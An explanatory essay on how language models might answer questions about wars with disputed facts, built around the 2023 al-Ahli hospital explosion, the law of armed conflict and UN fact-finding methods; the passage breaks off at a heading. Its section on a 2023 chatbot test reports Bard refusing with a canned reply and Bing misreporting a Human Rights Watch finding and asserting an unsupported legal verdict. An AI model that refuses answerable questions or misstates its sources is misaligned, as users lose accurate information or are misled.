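# How language models should answer questions about ongoing armed conflicts with disputed facts

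## What people ask about wars, and what a language model has to answer with

People now ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, about wars, often while the fighting continues and before anyone has established the facts. They ask who bombed a school, how many people died, and whether it was a war crime. A model has no investigators and cannot visit the school. Lawyers and United Nations investigators have long faced a similar difficulty, and they have written rules for it in the law of armed conflict and the working methods of commissions of inquiry. How far a language model could use those rules is an open question. An explosion at a hospital in Gaza in 2023 illustrates much of what makes such questions hard to answer.

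### The explosion at al-Ahli hospital

At 6:59 p.m. on 17 October 2023, ten days into the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel, a munition hit a paved area in the grounds of al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City, where many civilians had gathered to shelter from Israeli strikes. The Ministry of Health in Gaza, part of the Hamas-led administration, blamed Israel, while the Israeli military blamed a misfired rocket from Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group in Gaza. In the first hours, however, an aide to Israel's prime minister posted that the air force had hit a Hamas base inside a hospital, then deleted the post after Israel blamed the rocket.

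News organisations made mistakes in both directions about the hospital explosion. On the first evening, the New York Times led its home page with claims that an Israeli strike had killed at least 500 people. Six days later, its editors acknowledged that the early coverage had relied too heavily on claims by Hamas. The BBC apologised for a correspondent who had said on air that it was hard to see what the explosion could be other than an Israeli air strike. The Associated Press and CNN then pointed to a stray Palestinian rocket, partly because of Al Jazeera footage that showed a projectile bursting in the air seconds before the explosion. According to the news site TRENDS MENA, the New York Times traced that projectile to Israel and found that it had never come near the hospital, but did not say who was responsible for the explosion. AP and CNN corrected their stories, though AP kept its conclusion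 on the basis of other evidence.

The reported death toll also changed. The early figure of 500 killed seems to come from a mistranslation of a statement about 500 victims, which included the injured. The ministry then reported 471 dead and 342 injured. The director of al-Shifa, the hospital that received the casualties, put the dead at about 250, and a US intelligence report put them "at the low end of the 100 to 300 spectrum", according to VOA, the American state broadcaster. Israel disputes the ministry's number. Human Rights Watch (2023), a non-governmental organisation that investigates abuses in wars, could not corroborate it. It said that having more dead than injured was unusual and that the damage on the site looked too slight for so many deaths.

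The same organisation published one of the fullest investigations six weeks later. Its researchers worked remotely, using videos, photographs, satellite images and interviews with five witnesses. They measured the crater at roughly 90 by 60 centimetres and at most 40 centimetres deep, far too small for a large bomb. In a video filmed 160 metres away, they heard the sound of a munition with a motor. The burnt-out cars suggested burning rocket fuel. They concluded that an "apparent rocket-propelled munition", of a type Palestinian armed groups commonly use, had hit the grounds, and that a large air-dropped bomb was "highly unlikely". They did not say who had launched the munition or whether anyone had broken the laws of war.

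Fragments of the munition might have settled more of the dispute. The authorities in Gaza appear to have collected them, and a Hamas official promised to show them publicly, but another senior Hamas figure later said the missile had "dissolved like salt in the water". Human Rights Watch did determine that a misfired Palestinian rocket caused an earlier explosion, which killed seven civilians in Jabalya in 2021. In that case, its researchers had visited the site and had remnants to examine.

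The National (2023) reported that Hamas dismissed the al-Ahli findings as inconclusive and biased towards Israel. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths in London, raised a more technical objection. It tracked the seventeen visible rockets in the salvo that Israel had blamed and argued that all of them had burnt up their fuel in flight, leaving no fuel to feed the fire. It had concluded early on that the munition came from the direction of Israel, but in 2024 it still called the matter inconclusive. According to Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, most investigations reached the opposite conclusion about where it came from. Airwars itself worked on identifying al-Ahli's victims, not on the cause. The published evidence therefore favours a failed Palestinian rocket but doesn't prove it, and at least one serious investigation disagrees.

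The United States, Britain, France and Canada also backed the misfire account. Officials told the New York Times, in remarks carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, that the US assessment drew in part on intercepts Israel had supplied. Anyone who counts each government as separate support may therefore be counting some of the same evidence twice.

### Four kinds of question

People arguing about al-Ahli mix up four questions that need different evidence: what happened, who did it, whether it was lawful, and who is in the right in the war as a whole.

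Even the physical facts of what happened are not equally certain. Video establishes the time to the minute and the place to within a few metres. The evidence shows what type of munition was probably used. The number of dead is unknown, and the highest estimate is more than four times the lowest. A good answer would have to express certainty about the time and place but be quite uncertain about the number of dead.

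Establishing who was responsible requires identifying the people who launched the munition as well as the munition itself. "A rocket of a type that Palestinian groups use" is a weaker claim than "a Palestinian group fired it", but readers take the first to mean the second without noticing.

Whether the act was lawful depends on both of those answers and on other facts, such as what the attacker knew and was aiming at. Putting an act in a legal category, such as lawful attack or war crime, is called legal classification. At al-Ahli, the legal question depends on who was responsible. If Israel struck the compound, the argument is about the special protection that hospitals have. If a Palestinian rocket fell short, nobody was aiming at the hospital, but Human Rights Watch holds that launching such inaccurate rockets towards populated areas is unlawful in any case.

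Who is in the right in the war as a whole is a question about history, politics and morality, and measuring a crater does little to answer it. Whether a side's cause is just also doesn't establish whether it bombed a particular hospital. Asking a chatbot whether Hamas was justified in attacking Israel is therefore quite different from asking what hit al-Ahli, although people may expect the same tone in reply to both questions.

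### How many people ask

The Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, drew on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its *Digital News Report 2026*. The chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main source. The growth comes largely from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Southern and Eastern Europe. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, noted no rise in the United Kingdom or the United States. Among the youngest respondents, 17% use chatbots for news, compared with 5% among the oldest.

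These figures cover all news, so they don't measure how many people ask about wars, but some are still relevant. The most common use is asking a follow-up question, reported by 42% of users, and 33% ask a chatbot to judge how reliable a news source is, which is difficult when the facts of a strike are disputed. Use is higher among people on the very left (16%) and very right (15%), whom the Reuters Institute describes as more interested in news. Of those who use chatbots for news, 44% trust the news they get from them, compared with 17% of everyone else.

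Taken at face value, survey figures suggest that fewer than half of the people who use chatbots for news regularly check the original sources. Across 27 markets, 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source. The equivalent figure for search engines is 19%, but most of that gap exists because so few people use chatbots for news.

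### Where a model's answer comes from

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a large collection of text. The collection stops at some date, the training cut-off, and the model has no information about anything later. If a user asks about a strike after that date and the model has no other source, it will either acknowledge that it lacks the information or produce a plausible answer based on older strikes. Questions about events shortly before the cut-off may be worse, because the model can answer them, but mostly from early reports. A collection that ended in late October 2023 would include the headlines about 500 dead and the misread Al Jazeera footage, but few of the corrections. Training also favours claims that many writers repeated, and a dramatic first report will often be repeated more than its retraction.

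The mix of training text also varies by language. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) found that the pooled answers of three current models leaned towards Ukraine's side in all 112 languages tested, but much further in some than in others. Propaganda in the training text is one possible explanation for the difference, but the study did not trace the cause.

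Developers then train the model further, using sample answers, people's ratings of its replies, or written principles. This training usually adds little information about any particular war, but it affects how firmly the model states things, whether it lists perspectives, and which questions it declines. The typical errors here are withholding sound information and answering with almost no information in the smooth, assured style that raters liked.

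With web search, a chatbot can find pages published after the model's training cut-off, and the model writes an answer from them. Those pages may include yesterday's findings, but also yesterday's rumours, or ten articles that all rewrite one agency report. The model also still has to summarise them correctly.

An early test shows all three. Soon after the Human Rights Watch investigation came out, the GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world, asked four chatbots who had caused the al-Ahli explosion. ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard refused or pointed to their cut-off dates. Microsoft's Bing, which could search, answered. Asked whether Hamas had been justified in attacking Israel, Bard gave the same two sentences three times, saying that the conflict was complex and changing rapidly and that the user might try Google Search. A reply this uniform looks like a company rule,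 either trained into the model or imposed by a separate filter, and has little to do with the evidence on any one event.

Bing's answers about al-Ahli are more instructive because it had found good pages. It answered the same question three times. Two answers laid out the rival claims and said that no one had presented conclusive evidence. The third called a failed launch from Gaza "more likely", which is a defensible reading, but it also misreported its source in two places. Human Rights Watch had called a large air-dropped bomb highly unlikely, but Bing applied that judgment to "an Israeli airstrike", which also includes small missiles from drones and helicopters. Bing also stated that the explosion had violated the laws of war, which Human Rights Watch had expressly left for further inquiry.

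Dates were also a problem. When asked whether Israel had committed war crimes in Gaza, Bing once based most of its reply on accusations from "an 11-day war in May". That war was in 2021, but the reply didn't give the year, so a reader in late 2023 could easily have mistaken it for the war then under way.

These products have changed a lot since then. Bard has become Gemini, and the leading chatbots now all search the web, so they no longer refuse as they did in 2023. But errors in paraphrase and dating still arise when a model condenses other people's careful wording. The Reuters Institute found that Google doesn't show AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, for certain queries about breaking news. In its example, the Iran war, British users got no summary when they searched for the latest news but did get one for background. It is unclear whether "who bombed the hospital?"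 would count as breaking news or background a week after the bombing.

### Why look to the law of war and to commissions of inquiry

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how wars may be fought. It binds all sides equally, regardless of who started the war or who is in the right. Among other things, it requires all parties to respect and protect hospitals, the wounded and medical staff.

A commission of inquiry is a temporary body, usually created by the United Nations, that investigates alleged violations and reports its findings but does not hold trials. The UN Human Rights Council established one for the Occupied Palestinian Territory and Israel in 2021. Three days after the attack of 7 October 2023, the commission announced that it was collecting evidence of war crimes "committed by all sides".

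Both have advantages for anyone deciding how a chatbot should talk about wars. They are public, so a user who suspects bias can compare an answer with the rule behind it, which is hard to do with a company's private instructions. They were also written for war, where parties lie and withhold access. For *Treatment of detainees and hostages and attacks on medical facilities and personnel* (2024), the UN Commission of Inquiry sent Israel nine requests for information and access and received no reply. It went ahead with interviews and with online material whose place and time its staff had checked.

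They are also meant to apply to everyone. The UN's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry* (2026) covers killings by Israeli settlers and by Palestinian armed groups, using the same method and the same standard of proof (the strength of evidence a body requires before it states a finding) for both. A body that formally applies one standard can still reach unfair results.

Some of the habits look easy to copy. The UN human rights office is a permanent body that works in a similar way. Its *Attacks on hospitals during the escalation of hostilities in Gaza* (2024) sets out the Israeli military's claim that Hamas ran a command centre at al-Shifa hospital and adds that the office has been "unable to independently verify these assertions". A reader learns what the claim is, who makes it and how far anyone has checked it. The office also sent its draft to Israel and the State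 of Palestine for factual comments before publication, and both replied.

Such bodies may not make a finding on the incident a user asks about. Human Rights Watch had suggested that the UN commission investigate al-Ahli. The commission's 2024 report on medical facilities examines attacks on four Gaza hospitals in detail, but al-Ahli is not one of them.

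## What the law of armed conflict can and cannot settle about an attack

Even if someone proved who launched the munition at al-Ahli, a lawyer could not judge whether the launch was lawful without knowing what the attackers were aiming at, how much civilian harm they expected, and what precautions they took.

### The rules on attacks

The fullest legal text on attacks is the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), known as Additional Protocol I, which covers international armed conflicts. Its main rules on attacks concern distinction, proportionality and precautions.

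The principle of distinction, in Article 48, requires each party to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct its operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes "an effective contribution to military action" and if destroying or capturing it would bring "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. A house can therefore become a military objective when soldiers fire from it and stop being one when they leave. Article 51 also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those with weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target. Human Rights Watch's objection to inaccurate rockets fits that ban.

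The proportionality rule in IHL covers only incidental harm from an attack on a military objective, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* explains, so it does not apply to an attack aimed at civilians. Article 51 forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This test does not compare the two sides' losses, though people often call a war disproportionate because one side has lost far more people than the other. *Three Problems with the "As-If" Thesis of Proportionality*, a law article on an earlier Gaza war, complained that the term "gets bandied about but rarely defined precisely".

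Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions. Planners must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. They must call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the expected harm excessive, and must give effective advance warning unless circumstances do not permit it.

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not joined it. Customary law, which develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires it, covers most of that gap because it also binds states that have not ratified the treaty. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005) concluded in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*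 that the proportionality rule is customary law in both wars between states and civil wars. They concluded the same about the basic duty to take precautions in *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)*. The rule of distinction is also part of both treaty and customary law. The same basic rules therefore apply to Israeli, American and French pilots and to Hamas rocket crews.

### One apartment block, 40 deaths

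Suppose an air force drops a large bomb on an eight-storey apartment block at two in the morning, and 40 residents die. The death toll is the same in every version of the story.

If a commander strikes a residential building knowing that only residents are inside, the strike violates the rule of distinction. Because the building is a civilian object, there is no need to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and the strike would be unlawful even if every resident were away.

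An enemy brigade's command post in the basement would make the block a military objective, but the people upstairs would still be civilians. The question would then be whether the deaths the attacking commander expected were excessive compared with the military advantage. The commander could argue that 40 deaths were not excessive if the post was directing an offensive that would stall without it, but that would be very hard to argue if the basement held two off-duty soldiers and a few rifles. Informed people disagree about a wide range of cases between these two.

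The command post helps the attacker's case only if the attacker knew about it. A commander who did not know, and bombed the block to frighten the district, acted unlawfully even though there was a military target underneath. The brigade may have left the evening before the strike, after surveillance that afternoon had shown officers coming and going. If the commander had checked everything that could feasibly be checked, the strike may still be lawful, although it killed 40 people and achieved nothing. But if an analyst had reported trucks leaving and nobody read the report, the attacker probably failed in the duty to verify.

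Suppose next that the air force telephoned the residents an hour before bombing the command post. Failing to warn them could itself have been a violation. A warning that empties most of the building also lowers the number of deaths the commander can expect. But residents who stay are still civilians, and a warning doesn't make it lawful to bomb a block with no military target in it. Since 40 people died anyway, a lawyer would ask whether the calls reached them, whether they had anywhere to go, and whether the commander could see they were still inside.

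Finally, suppose the air force had a smaller bomb that would have destroyed the basement and killed perhaps five people. If using it was feasible, using the large one was a violation, even if 40 deaths would not have been excessive. If the smaller bomb could not have reached the basement, using the large one was not a violation for this reason.

The brigade had obligations as well. The Protocol requires parties to avoid, as far as feasible, placing military objectives in densely populated areas, and it forbids them to use civilians as shields. Under the Protocol, such a violation does not release the attacker from its own duties towards those civilians. Both sides may therefore have broken the law in the incident that caused the 40 deaths, and an answer that mentions only the bomb or only the command post is incomplete.

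### What outsiders rarely see

Investigators at the block can find the rubble, the bodies and perhaps a recording of the warning. But several of the versions differ instead in the surveillance file, the list of available bombs and the estimate of expected deaths, which armies rarely publish. *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, Gisel's report on a 2016 meeting of about 20 experts in Quebec, gives this secrecy as one reason why judging a particular attack is "rarely a straightforward matter". The other reason is that the rules are general and leave some of their main concepts undefined.

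Hindsight can also distort judgments of proportionality. The test concerns the harm and advantage the attacker could expect, but a reviewer who knows that 40 people died may struggle to see how an estimate of five could have been reasonable. Australia and several other states declared when ratifying Additional Protocol I that commanders have to decide on the information available to them at the time.

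Deaths are still evidence of what a commander expected. A commander who bombs a residential block at night can hardly claim to have expected it to be empty. Each further strike of the same kind makes a claim of surprise less believable, although lawyers disagree about whether a series of strikes can be judged by its combined effect. As Gisel recounts, judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia suggested that repeated attacks in a legal grey area might be unlawful because of their cumulative effect. A committee reviewing NATO's 1999 bombing for the same tribunal's prosecutor replied that a series of lawful attacks does not add up to a crime.

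An army's own policy can be stricter than the law, which makes news reports easy to misread. NATO said its standard in Libya was "zero expectation" of civilian death or injury, and that this went beyond IHL. A pilot can break such a policy without breaking the law, and dropping the policy doesn't change a government's legal obligations. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reported that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a Pentagon programme that called for measures such as real-time mapping of where civilians were. Officials told the reporter that the programme would almost certainly have reduced harm to civilians. That is a serious criticism of the decision, but it doesn't settle whether any particular strike was unlawful.

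### Four legal labels

War crimes and genocide are separate categories in law, although people use "war crime" for almost any terrible act in war and "genocide" for the worst of them. The most widely cited definitions are in the Rome Statute (International Criminal Court, 2021), the founding treaty of the permanent court in The Hague that tries individuals. The court's *Elements of Crimes* lists what a prosecutor must prove for each offence.

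| Label | What happened | Mental element |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of IHL | A party to the war broke one of its rules, for example by failing to take feasible precautions | No criminal intent required; for proportionality, the test is what the attacker could reasonably expect |
| War crime | A person committed a serious violation on the court's list, such as directing an attack at civilians | Usually intent and knowledge; for an attack on civilians, intent to make them the target |
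| Crime against humanity | A person committed murder, deportation, torture or another listed act as part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population | Intent for the act itself, plus knowledge that it was part of that wider attack, or the intention that it should be |
| Genocide | A person killed members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, or committed one of four other listed acts against it | Intent to destroy the group, in whole or in part, as such |

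A party to a war is responsible for a violation of IHL even if no individual committed a crime. The experts in Quebec gave the example of an army that assigns an untrained officer a decision beyond that officer's competence. If the resulting attack is disproportionate, the army has violated IHL, whether or not the officer is guilty of a crime.

The criminal standard for a disproportionate attack is also higher. The Protocol forbids harm that is "excessive", but the Rome Statute makes an attack a crime only when the harm is "clearly excessive" and the attacker knew it would be. The *Elements of Crimes* require the attacker to have made that value judgement personally, which is an exception to the normal rule for such crimes. The strike on the apartment block could therefore be unlawful without being a war crime. The Rome Statute also lists this crime only for international wars, although the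 underlying rule applies in civil wars too.

The same strike could form part of a crime against humanity if it belonged to a campaign against civilians that a state or organisation pursued as a policy. Crimes against humanity don't require a war. Killing one person can be genocide if the killer intends to destroy the victim's group and the act belongs to a manifest pattern of similar conduct. Killing many thousands without that intent is not genocide, though it may well be a crime against humanity. Judges can infer intent from the circumstances, and much of the dispute over genocide in Gaza is about whether the circumstances there support that inference.

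A model that has only news reports of a strike can seldom determine whether the strike was legal, but it can often give a correct conditional answer. For example, "If the building had no military use and the commander knew that, bombing it was a war crime" is accurate and tells the user which missing facts matter. Bing stated flatly that the al-Ahli explosion had violated the laws of war, without giving the conditions under which that would be true.

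### Who started the war is a separate legal question

Lawyers also call IHL *jus in bello*, the law in war. The law on resorting to force, *jus ad bellum*, comes mainly from the United Nations Charter. The Charter forbids states to use force against each other's territory or independence, with exceptions such as self-defence. The Protocol's preamble separates the two bodies of law by stating that nothing in the Protocol legitimises aggression and that its protections apply whatever the origin of the conflict or the causes of the parties. The Protocol's definition of "attacks" covers violence "in offence or in defence".

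A pilot in an invading air force commits no war crime by destroying a tank, but a defender who deliberately bombs an apartment block does. The leaders who ordered the invasion may be guilty of a different crime, aggression, which the Rome Statute limits to people who control or direct a state's political or military action. The International Criminal Court cannot try nationals of a state outside the treaty for aggression unless the UN Security Council refers the case. Russia is outside the treaty and can veto a referral. The court therefore has no aggression case over Ukraine because it lacks jurisdiction, and a model would be wrong to take the absence of a case as a sign that the invasion was lawful.

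The word "proportionality" adds to the confusion, because the law on resorting to force has its own test for it, which concerns the scale of a state's use of force in self-defence. A user who asks whether Israel's response to 7 October was proportionate may mean the whole war, one air strike, or the ratio of deaths.

### Is IHL neutral ground for a model?

A company that wants one policy for users in Kyiv and Moscow, or in Tel Aviv and Gaza, might reason like this:

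1. IHL binds both sides equally, whoever is in the right.
2. Nearly all states accept it, usually including the governments of the people who are arguing.
3. It supplies common terms, so that people with opposite sympathies can apply the same words to the same facts.
4. A model that judges attacks by IHL therefore takes no side in the war.

The conclusion needs all three premises. If the rules were unequal, they would favour one party. If few states accepted them, they would be one camp's rules. If their terms had no shared meaning, each side would interpret them to support its own verdict.

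#### Equal rules and unequal armies

IHL clearly applies equally to all sides, but critics object that in effect it condemns the weapons weaker groups rely on while only regulating those of stronger armies. An army with satellites, guided bombs and staff lawyers can comply with the rules and still kill a great many people, while a poorly armed group whose only long-range weapon is an unguided rocket violates them whenever it fires at a town.

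Stronger armies also complain about the law. When states drafted the Protocol, France voted against Article 51 because it "would seriously hamper the conduct of defensive military operations against an invader", as Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck report. France later joined without a reservation on that point. More recently, JUSTICE, a journal of Jewish lawyers, published the complaint that a group like Hamas might make itself immune from attack under the Protocol simply by taking cover among civilians. This overstates the rule, because the Protocol bans civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage, and extensive harm can be lawful if the advantage is great enough.

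Defenders of applying the same rules to both sides argue that the rules exist to protect civilians, who have the same claim to safety whichever army is nearby. Daniel Statman, a philosopher who helped to draft the Israeli army's code of ethics, argues in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* that the other side's murders do not weaken one's own duty. Nearly every party also believes that its cause is just, so a rule that was looser for the just side would soon be looser for everyone. Equal rules still take account of capacity, because an attacker must take all *feasible* precautions, and more is feasible for an army with drones and guided bombs. The Protocol also allows irregular fighters to keep their legal status where the nature of the fighting prevents them from distinguishing themselves from civilians, if they carry their arms openly before and during an attack.

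These replies are persuasive about how soldiers should fight, but they are less useful to a model that answers questions. A Ukrainian who asks about the war may care most about who invaded whom, which IHL excludes by design. A model that discussed only conduct would treat both armies alike and omit one side's main complaint. It can avoid this by addressing the invasion separately, under the UN Charter.

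#### How much states have accepted

Every state has ratified the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, and nobody disputes that the principle of proportionality exists, but states disagree about the details. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and Article 52 has a similar presumption for homes and schools. The US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual used to deny that any such legal presumption existed. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* recounts the manual's reasoning, which was that a presumption could encourage defenders to mix with civilians and so put civilians at greater risk.

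In 2023 the US Department of Defense reversed its position. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Some uncertainty remains about how much doubt should stop an attack. According to a Lawfare commentary, no authority or scholar claims that the slightest doubt is enough. The department's manual also doesn't make clear whether a commander who decides honestly but unreasonably has violated the law, according to a commentary from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy.

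Fewer states have accepted the definitions of crimes in the Rome Statute. The statute had 125 member states in January 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *Rome Statute*, and the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel were not among them. Armed groups cannot join such treaties, but customary law binds them, so a model can fairly say that the basic rules on attacks apply to everyone. When it relies on a presumption from the Protocol or a definition from the Rome Statute, it should name that text, since a government it is discussing may never have agreed to it.

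#### Whether the terms mean the same to everyone

Whether harm to civilians is "excessive" is the hardest question for the law to settle. In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested whether experts apply the term consistently. They gave two wartime scenarios to 289 academics in law and ethics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens, and asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate. The experts did not converge. Americans and non-Americans differed widely among both academics and officers, and Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. These questionnaire answers are no guide to how either army behaves in a real war.

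Unlike the general public, however, the academics and officers changed their answers when legally relevant facts changed. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, also found that the judgements of 331 legal experts on targeted killings depended on relevant facts. People who know the law seem to agree on what makes an attack worse but not on when it becomes unlawful.

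What follows from the survey is disputed. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical article about it, argues that such wide disagreement among the experts casts serious doubt on whether they can offer practical guidance. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute concludes more mildly that the principle of proportionality should focus on the process before an attack and the investigation after it. An older commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which Gisel cites, holds that some cases leave no room for doubt, and that civilians' interests should prevail where there is hesitation. All three positions are compatible with a rule that a model can be firm about extreme cases, such as levelling a full apartment block to kill one rifleman, but has no basis for a confident verdict on the cases in between.

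The word "civilian" is less precise than it seems. The Protocol defines civilians as everyone outside the armed forces and a few related categories, and protects them except "for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities. Lawyers disagree about what counts as a direct part, so a man who drives ammunition to the front twice a week may be a lawful target all week, only while driving, or not at all. Two honest reports of the same strike can therefore list the same dead but differ on how many were civilians.

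"Occupied" divides people even more sharply, because it implies that the territory doesn't belong to the occupier. The Protocol is meant to keep occupation separate from ownership. Under Article 4, neither occupation nor the application of the treaty affects a territory's legal status. The rules on attacks apply wherever an attack takes place, so a model can assess a strike in Crimea without first deciding who owns Crimea.

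Other legal questions can't be answered without deciding a disputed point. The Rome Statute makes it a war crime for an occupying power to transfer its own civilians into occupied territory, so whether that rule covers Israeli settlements in the West Bank depends on whether the West Bank is occupied. Israel has long disputed that it is, but the International Court of Justice (the UN's highest court) and most governments hold that it is. A model that reported this as an even split would create a false balance.

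## How commissions of inquiry decide what they may state as fact

Most arguments about an attack involve both facts and law, and the people who know the facts are often the ones under suspicion. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) has faced this problem often, having supported or sent out close to 50 commissions and fact-finding missions between 1992 and 2015. Its handbook from that work, *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions* (2015), gives non-binding advice that each commission adapts.

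### From the mandate to the interviews

A commission's mandate is the resolution or order that creates it. Some mandates are narrow, such as the 2004 mandate for Côte d'Ivoire, which covered alleged violations connected with a single march in Abidjan. Others cover a whole country for years, in language so general that the members have to interpret it, and some cover only one side's conduct. Before they investigate, the members write terms of reference that fix the period, territory, parties, bodies of law and standard of proof.

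The staff then draw up a collection plan. It lists what they need to know, who might know it, how to reach those people, which staff member will do so and by when. For the apartment block with a command post in its basement, the staff might need to know when the officers left and whether anyone telephoned a warning. They number every item they collect and record when, where and from whom they obtained it.

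OHCHR treats victims, eyewitnesses, alleged perpetrators and the investigators' own observations as primary sources, and press articles, second-hand testimony and reports by non-governmental organisations as secondary. *Report on Digitally Derived Evidence Used in UN Human Rights Fact-Finding Missions* (Ali, de La Bourdonnaye and colleagues, 2020) examined mission reports on countries including Syria, Myanmar and Burundi. It concluded that secondary sources can support a finding only alongside a primary source, so newspaper articles about a strike are not enough on their own, however many there are.

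Interviews are one of the main ways commissions gather evidence. Investigators hold them in private, partly for the witness's safety and partly because witnesses who hear each other may change their accounts. They begin with open questions and then ask how the witness knows each thing. The same witness may say both "I saw the soldiers leave at six" and "everyone knew the soldiers had gone", but only the first statement is eyewitness evidence.

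### Rating the source and the information separately

For each item, an investigator judges separately how reliable the source is and how credible the information is. In OHCHR's sample record for a confidential report on prison conditions, supplied by an official of the prison staff union, the document "seems authentic" but may need more corroboration. The official rates only "medium" for reliability, with access to confidential information but a possible bias as a union leader. A single score would hide cases where an honest source passes on a false rumour or a dishonest one hands over a genuine document.

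Commissions will consider evidence from a party to the war. Members of the UN commission on Libya interviewed senior officials of the Gaddafi regime in custody, and some of them confirmed what victims had said. OHCHR also describes an armed group that posted photographs of a captured soldier on Facebook, with his name and the date and place of his capture, and a few days later posted a photograph of him dead. The group meant the posts to threaten other soldiers, but they were also useful evidence against it. OHCHR warns, however, that suspects may point investigators towards someone else's crimes, and that someone may have planted a document for investigators to find. A local person who knows what official papers look like may notice that such a document is missing a stamp.

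The Israeli aide's deleted post about al-Ahli, which attributed the explosion to the air force, shows why both judgements matter. Many mission reports treat a government's admission as primary evidence, and an admission usually deserves more weight than a denial because it goes against the speaker's interests. But an investigator would want to know whether the aide had heard this from the air force or had only read it online, in which case the post would be just another rumour.

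Investigators also have to avoid rejecting good witnesses. Trauma can make an honest account inconsistent. If a witness describes trees that are no longer there, somebody may have cut them down since, so OHCHR tells investigators to go back and ask.

### Corroboration, and when three reports count as one

Whatever standard of proof a commission adopts, OHCHR expects it to corroborate the incidents it reports. Investigators look for two more independent, reliable sources that agree with the primary source, though one may be enough if the primary source is reliable. An investigator's own observation can count as corroboration, for example seeing scars that fit a man's account of being tortured by soldiers. Victims of sexual violence often have no second witness, so investigators check whether the details match what they know about the place, the unit and its methods, and whether similar cases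 form a pattern. These checks provide weaker support, particularly once the pattern has been in the news.

Simple arithmetic shows why the sources have to be independent. Suppose the evidence so far is evenly balanced, so that the odds of a claim being true are 1 to 1. A witness then supports the claim, and such testimony is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. Two more witnesses, who have never met the first or each other, give equally good accounts. Each multiplies the odds by four again:

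1 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so the odds are 64 to 1, or about 98%.

Now suppose that three newspapers carry the claim, but all quote the same official. Once the official has spoken, the papers would print the statement whether or not it was true, so the second and third reports add no evidence. The odds stay at 4 to 1, which leaves a one in five chance that the claim is wrong, compared with one in 65 for the three independent witnesses.

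Many sources are partly independent. If the second newspaper makes enough calls of its own to weed out half of the false stories, while still printing all the true ones, its report doubles the odds to 8 to 1, or 89%. Commissions don't calculate like this, and nobody could say that a witness is worth exactly 4 to 1, but the arithmetic is a fair guide to how much a repeated claim should persuade anyone. Four governments backed the misfire account of al-Ahli. If each were an independent source worth 4 to 1, together they would bring the odds to 256 to 1, but if they had all relied on the same Israeli intercepts, the odds would be 4 to 1. The right figure is probably in between, since the intercepts were only part of the American evidence.

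Citations can mislead in the same way. At hearings before the International Court of Justice in January 2026, Myanmar's lead counsel, Christopher Staker, warned the judges that a report cited for a fact may not support it, let alone prove it, according to Courthouse News. The warning is sound, although Staker had an interest in giving it because he was defending a state accused of genocide. A footnote may cite a respected organisation's report that only repeats a press agency's claim.

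### Photographs, video and satellite images

OHCHR asks whether any video or photograph has been altered, whether the incident really happened, and whether the people shown did what they seem to be doing. Investigators usually look first for the earliest copy, because footage from an old war often turns up again with a new caption. They then try to geolocate it by matching visible features, such as a minaret, a road junction or a line of hills, to maps and satellite images. Shadows, weather and the time of the first upload help establish when it was filmed. Finally, they compare it with other footage and witness accounts. If the person who filmed it is available, OHCHR advises watching it with them and asking them to explain it.

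Verification takes time and does not always succeed. Investigators for the UN's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2025) examined more than 500 public videos and geolocated 247. Many showed Russian drones attacking people and houses along the Dnipro river. Russian Telegram channels had posted such videos, one with the message "We burned another house". The footage was therefore evidence of who carried out the attacks and what they intended, which a bystander's video seldom provides.

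A genuine video can still support a false conclusion. The Al Jazeera footage from the night of the al-Ahli explosion was real, but the assumption that it showed the projectile that hit the hospital was mistaken. OHCHR's handbook dates from 2015, before anyone could generate convincing footage of an air strike from a text prompt, so the question about alteration is now harder to answer.

Satellite images are harder for the parties to stage, but they show less. OHCHR prints two pictures of a mosque, one of it standing on 8 March 2011 and one of it in ruins on 14 March. They narrow its destruction to six days, and investigators can check witnesses' dates against that period, but the pictures do not show who destroyed it. Investigators also need a rough date and place from witnesses or the press before they can order the right images. Ali and colleagues found that missions mostly treat satellite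 images as primary information, while written posts on social media need rigorous corroboration.

### The ladder of standards of proof

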